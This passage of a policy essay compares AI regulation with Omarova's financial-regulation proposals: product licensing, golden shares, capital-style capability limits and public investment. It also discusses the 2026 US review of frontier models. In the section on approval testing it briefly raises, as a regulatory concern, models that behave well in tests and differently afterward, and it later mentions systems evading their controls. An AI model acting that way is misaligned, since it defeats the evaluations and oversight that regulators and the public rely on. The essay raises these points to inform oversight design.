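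The part about spreading resembles layering. The rest is what Omarova would call a micro-level rule, since regulators look mainly at what one model can do. Hacker and colleagues object that this contradicts decades of research on finance, where systemic risk comes from how the parts interact. Smaller models built deep into essential infrastructure could escape the rule, while a large model that few people use falls under it. The standard also moves as rivals advance, so a model may no longer count as one of the most advanced even though its users and dangers are the same as before.

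Hacker and colleagues accept the practical case for the threshold. A count of operations gives developers a clear line, spares small companies and lets regulators concentrate on the most likely sources of trouble. But they object that the act presents this choice about enforcement as a definition of risk. A law can reasonably cover only the largest models without implying that the others can't cause systemic harm.

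The dispute over which risks to list supports Omarova's point about technical language. During negotiations over the Code of Practice, participants disagreed about whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to harms such as discrimination, which already affect many people. The final code specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, although developers must consider it when they look for further risks. There may be good reasons for this ranking, but it is a judgment about whose harm to address first.

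Oddly, the term's original meaning got little attention. In a chapter on the AI Act as it stood in early 2023 (*The European Union's Approach to Artificial Intelligence*), Keller, Martins Pereira and Lucas Pires (2024) found that the Act's central category of "high risk" left out risks to the stability of the financial system, and that existing financial rules did not fill the gap.

Hacker and colleagues propose a broader test with four criteria: how large the harm is, whether it damages society beyond the sum of individual injuries, whether it is irreversible, and whether complex connections let it spread unpredictably. They apply these criteria at four levels. A single model may fail everywhere at once, or several similar models may fail together. A large platform may spread a model's output, as the social network X did when its chatbot, Grok, produced sexual images of people without their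 consent. Or an institution may build a model into its decisions, as police forces do when they use predictions based on biased records to decide where to patrol.

This covers much that Omarova's mechanisms miss, especially irreversible harm. They think the way borrowing and cash shortages spread instability in finance is clear and measurable, but that AI systems connect in more opaque ways and feed back on themselves. So they think regulators also need complex systems theory, the study of how small disturbances can grow until a tightly connected system fails as a whole.

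They are probably right that finance is not enough, but moving beyond it makes risks harder to add up. Bank supervisors can total a bank's exposures because all of them are measured in money. There is no common unit for a biased hiring decision and a slightly higher chance of a pandemic. Hacker and colleagues apply their criteria to large-scale discrimination, false information from AI models and environmental damage, and conclude that all three can be systemic. They exclude isolated errors, such as a wrong birthday, but deciding when many isolated errors become systemic remains a matter of judgment.

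## Would her forms of public control work for AI?

Omarova's remedies could give a government useful powers over AI developers, but the most direct one, approval before release, depends on measuring risks that nobody yet knows how to measure. She set out most of them before *New Tech v. New Deal*, and she designed them for finance. Some would control what a firm may sell, while others would give the government a seat on the firm's board or make the government an investor.

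### Approval before sale

In *License to Deal* (2012), Omarova proposed that a financial firm should need a government license for each complex product before selling it, as a drug company does for a new medicine. Finance had a precedent from 1974 to 2000, when a federal agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, had to approve new futures contracts before exchanges could trade them. Congress then ended that requirement, which is why the Chicago exchanges could certify their own Bitcoin futures in 2017.

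An applicant would have to pass three tests:

- economic purpose: the product meets a real business need that existing products do not, and this need significantly outweighs its use for speculation or regulatory arbitrage
- institutional capacity: the firm has the money, staff and controls to manage the product's risks
- systemic effects: the product does not threaten the stability of the financial system or conflict with wider public policy

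A new commission would have 90 days to decide and could extend the review up to three times, by 90 days each time. It could also attach conditions or allow a limited trial.

Omarova's best example is a security that Goldman Sachs built in 2007 so that a client, the hedge fund Paulson & Co., could bet against risky mortgages. Goldman later paid $550 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the deal. Under her system, Goldman would have had to explain the deal to a regulator beforehand, and Omarova thinks it would have struggled to show either that the deal had an economic purpose or that it wouldn't harm the financial system.

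Putting the burden of proof on the firm matters as much as the veto, because the firm knows the product best and has reasons to withhold what it knows. Omarova considered a milder system in which regulators could review products but not block them. She doubted that it would work, because firms that did not fear refusal would disclose less, and everyone would ignore the regulators' warnings while prices were rising.

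Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, adopted the three tests for fintech in her 2022 book *Driverless Finance*. A hostile reviewer from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that Allen describes what might go wrong without estimating how likely it is. He also noted that most fintech firms are outside the government's safety net. If the payment service Venmo makes clear that its accounts are uninsured, he argued, customers who lose money have made their own choice.

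The point about customers who know the terms is fair, but it doesn't help much with AI, because a hospital can suffer an AI-assisted cyberattack without having agreed to use the model. The complaint about missing probabilities is harder to answer, and it applies more strongly to AI.

### Applying the tests to a frontier model

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that writes software, finds security flaws and helps with research in biology.

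The developer can easily name an economic purpose, since writing software counts as one. Weighing good uses against bad ones is harder. Omarova could treat speculation as a sign that a firm had built a derivative for the wrong reason. But the skill that lets a hospital find a security flaw in its own network also lets a criminal find it, so the developer's reasons for building the model say little about whether its good uses outweigh the bad. The test works better on narrow products. A tool whose only real market is making sexual images of people without their consent would fail it. Omarova would also tie each approval to particular users and uses, so a regulator could start by approving the general model only for security teams it had vetted.

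A regulator could get its clearest answers from the test of institutional capacity. It can check whether the developer guards the model against theft, watches for misuse and can withdraw the model quickly. Omarova would let regulators demand extra capital for a risky product, and an AI regulator could demand insurance. If the $20 billion company in the earlier example had to insure against the full damage, it would need insurers willing to cover the $80 billion it could not pay itself. But the test has little value if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, because the developer's own controls then no longer matter.

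The systemic effects test would be the hardest to apply to AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) compared frontier AI with medicines, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve before sale. Drug regulators know many of the things that can go wrong, for instance that new drugs often damage the liver, and they have established ways to measure that damage. With AI, people may be able to identify a danger without being able to estimate its probability, and there may be other dangers that nobody has foreseen. Carpenter and Ezell point out that even the financial stress tests before 2008 failed to include a large enough fall in house prices.

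Rare disasters are hard to rule out even when testers know what to look for. If a model completes *n* independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble real use. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training may teach advanced models to behave well in tests and differently afterward. In that case, more trials of the same kind would not help.

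Neither side can therefore prove its case, whether the developer is arguing that the model is safe or the regulator that it is dangerous, so whoever bears the burden of proof loses. Omarova would put the burden on the developer, which is reasonable when a mistake could be irreversible, but a regulator who applied her rule strictly might never approve a frontier model. Her test doesn't specify how much unmeasured risk is acceptable, so someone would still have to decide that.

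### What counts as a product?

Omarova admitted that whether her scheme was workable might depend on how it defined a "product". A bank could change a few terms of an approved derivative and call it the same product. She wanted firms to determine in writing whether each significant change required a new approval.

The problem is worse for AI. A drug is a particular molecule, but as Carpenter and Ezell explain, a model's abilities can change when someone trains it further or connects it to new software. The company that makes the change may not have built the model, and may know too little about it to test it properly. If every change needed approval, the regulator would receive more applications than it could handle, but without any such requirement, a developer could win approval for a mild version and strengthen it later.

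Carpenter and Ezell also note that a failed drug usually sits on a shelf and harms nobody, but thieves can steal an unreleased model and use it. Approval before sale might therefore come too late, and the government might also have to approve large training runs. Other countries would need similar rules, or developers could train their models abroad.

On the other hand, AI has one advantage over derivatives. Omarova feared that the number of financial products would overwhelm her commission. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and they need data centers so large that a regulator could probably detect them. (This could change if training becomes much cheaper.)

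In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell concluded that the conditions for effective approval might not exist yet, though they could develop. The FDA took decades to acquire its powers. A 1906 law let the government act against drugs already on sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. The system still has gaps. By 2013, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised for drugs approved in 2008. AI regulators could also learn from experience, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe might happen before the regulators have learned enough.

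### Licensing without a license

In 2026 the US government began to control the release of frontier models without passing a licensing law. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models and stated that it did not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing."

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and a related model, Fable. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic shut the models down, saying it could not enforce such a rule. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration reportedly cleared it for a broad launch in early July. By mid-July Fable was available again, with tighter restrictions.

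The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps amount to licensing. It accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model. But in August the administration declined to publish the final version of its voluntary framework, so outsiders cannot see the standards or tell whether officials are favoring a company for political reasons. The center wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

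Cato's Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, agrees that this is licensing in disguise and calls it worse than formal licensing. He reports that officials justified the export controls with verbal evidence and no expert evaluation. But he also opposes formal approval, because he expects politicians to use it against companies they dislike. He thinks that danger is especially great for AI because it produces speech. Approval could also protect the largest developers from competition, since small companies can less easily afford months of testing and reporting. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval works best in industries with only a few large firms, which makes this problem awkward for supporters of licensing.

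The episode supports Omarova's view that a review is much more effective when the government can block a release, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It also shows why the safeguards she proposed matter. In the summer of 2026, developers had no written criteria, deadlines, appeals or independent public council to watch the regulator. These would have made political favoritism easier to spot and to challenge in court, but they could not have prevented it entirely, because a test as broad as "systemic effects" leaves officials wide discretion.

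### Inside the company

Bank regulators monitor banks as well as granting approvals. Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators see hundreds, if not thousands, of indicators of how a bank is doing each quarter. They found nothing comparable for AI developers.

Two proposals from late 2026 would bring AI closer to this model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators inside AI companies and for government power to block risky training. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside the companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

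Evaluators working inside AI companies could see failed tests and unreleased models, which a regulator approving products before sale might miss. But access is not enough. Omarova cites the Office of Thrift Supervision, which repeatedly failed to stop the risky practices of Washington Mutual, the largest savings bank it supervised. AI evaluators would also need the authority to halt a project and bosses willing to back them.

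David Sacks, who advises Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that a leading company is asking for rules that suit itself and burden its rivals. It deserves attention because Anthropic could afford compliance costs that a newcomer couldn't. But a company that sincerely feared its own technology would ask for much the same rules, so the request alone proves little. Better evidence would be which rules the company resists and whether small developers are exempt.

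Omarova would go further than evaluators. In *Bank Governance and Systemic Stability* (2017), she proposed giving the government a "golden share" in every systemically important bank. The share carries control rights but no claim on profits. In normal times the government's directors would mostly watch and report. If a warning sign appeared, such as falling capital or a surge in lending across the economy, they would take control of the board until they had fixed the problem. Omarova insists that this is neither nationalization nor a bailout, since the aim is to act before either becomes necessary.

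For an AI developer, the warning signs might include the theft of a model or evidence that a system was evading its controls. A government director could then stop a training run without waiting for a court or a new law. Of Omarova's proposals, this one best addresses the worry that some AI harms are irreversible. It also gives a lot of power to officials who might misjudge the signs or invent them.

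The government would also have to choose which companies to cover. Omarova has suggested a golden share in each bank above a certain size. In an article opposing her idea, the Cato Institute calls an earlier size threshold in bank regulation arbitrary, because there was no objective reason to treat a $50 billion bank as systemically important but not a $25 billion bank. A threshold for golden shares, in banks or in AI developers, could be criticized for the same reason. Still, an imperfect threshold may be better than covering every company or none.

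### Capital ratios and capability limits

Bank regulators also set numerical limits. If a bank has $100 of assets and $8 of its owners' money, it can lose $8 before its creditors lose anything. A minimum capital ratio forces owners to keep such a cushion, though its right size is always open to dispute.

In November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Their suggested yardstick, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of *N* words (or pieces of words), it is

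perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If a model gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive words, its perplexity is 4. A perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit would stop developers from going below a certain number.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects a limit to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. A model could then get much better at hacking without getting better at predicting text.

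Banks game their capital ratios too, and Omarova warns regulators not to rely on them too heavily. Gaming is therefore a reason to combine several measures rather than give up on measuring. A more serious weakness in the comparison is that capital absorbs losses and perplexity doesn't. A model just inside the limit could be harmless or catastrophic depending on who has it and what controls are in place. The closest equivalent to capital in OpenAI's plan is the requirement for safeguards, and the plan needs a way to measure those too.

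### Should experts stand above politics?

In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed "technoprudentialism," which would govern AI somewhat as international bodies oversee financial stability. *Technoprudentialism* (2023), from Bremmer's consulting firm Eurasia Group, names the Financial Stability Board and the International Monetary Fund among its models. Experts working "above" geopolitics would identify global risks from AI and reduce them before they cause harm, without stifling innovation.

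Omarova would probably like technoprudentialism's attention to the whole system but distrust its faith in experts. In *Technology v. Technocracy*, she argues that financial regulators divide problems among specialists and treat them as narrow technical questions, while technology changes the system as a whole. How much innovation to give up for a smaller chance of disaster is a political choice, even if a committee of scientists makes it.

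Her position is less consistent than this contrast suggests. *Investors, Financiers, and Entrepreneurs* (Omarova 2026) recommends treating public investment as "a technical design challenge rather than an ideological battleground," but adds that elected institutions must still set the goals. Bremmer and Suleyman could say the same about AI, and rival governments might agree on how to test a model long before they agree on other matters. Expert bodies seem most useful for technical work of this kind, provided they do not also decide which risks the public should accept.

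### Public money and public shares

Hockett and Omarova (2018), in *Private Wealth and Public Goods*, proposed a National Investment Authority, a federal institution that would plan and finance long-term development. They modeled it partly on the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which financed recovery from the Depression and later the war effort. In a 2026 essay for the Roosevelt Institute, Omarova describes two main arms. One would lend for infrastructure, bundle the loans and sell bonds backed by them. The other would join public pension funds in buying shares in risky or transformative projects. The Federal Reserve would support the authority by buying its bonds and lending to it when necessary.

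This combines pooling with a public guarantee, which is much of what Omarova criticizes in private finance. She would reply that the public would finally control the investments it was backing. That might realign control with liability, but it would not make bad investments any safer.

Her case for this control rests on finance's use of public credit, so public ownership of AI would need another basis, such as preventing harm to outsiders or protecting national security. Recent American policy relies on national security. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). His administration later took a stake in the chipmaker Intel and a golden share in U.S. Steel. Omarova notes that the government had rarely done such things in peacetime. These deals show that public ownership is politically possible, but they don't show that it makes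 companies safer.

Ownership could even give the government a reason to weaken safety rules. Suppose it owns 10 percent of an AI company worth $500 billion, and a safety rule delays a release and cuts the company's value by a fifth. The government loses $10 billion on paper. A golden share avoids this conflict because it carries no right to profits. But a government in a race with China might still prefer a fast release to a safe one, and a board seat would help it get the faster release.

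Public investment seems more promising where it does not give the government a reason to want faster AI development. Omarova argues that private markets underfund projects with large benefits to society but uncertain profits. Independent testing laboratories and research on controlling AI systems fit that description. A public investor could pay for both without owning any part of the companies whose models the laboratories and researchers examine.
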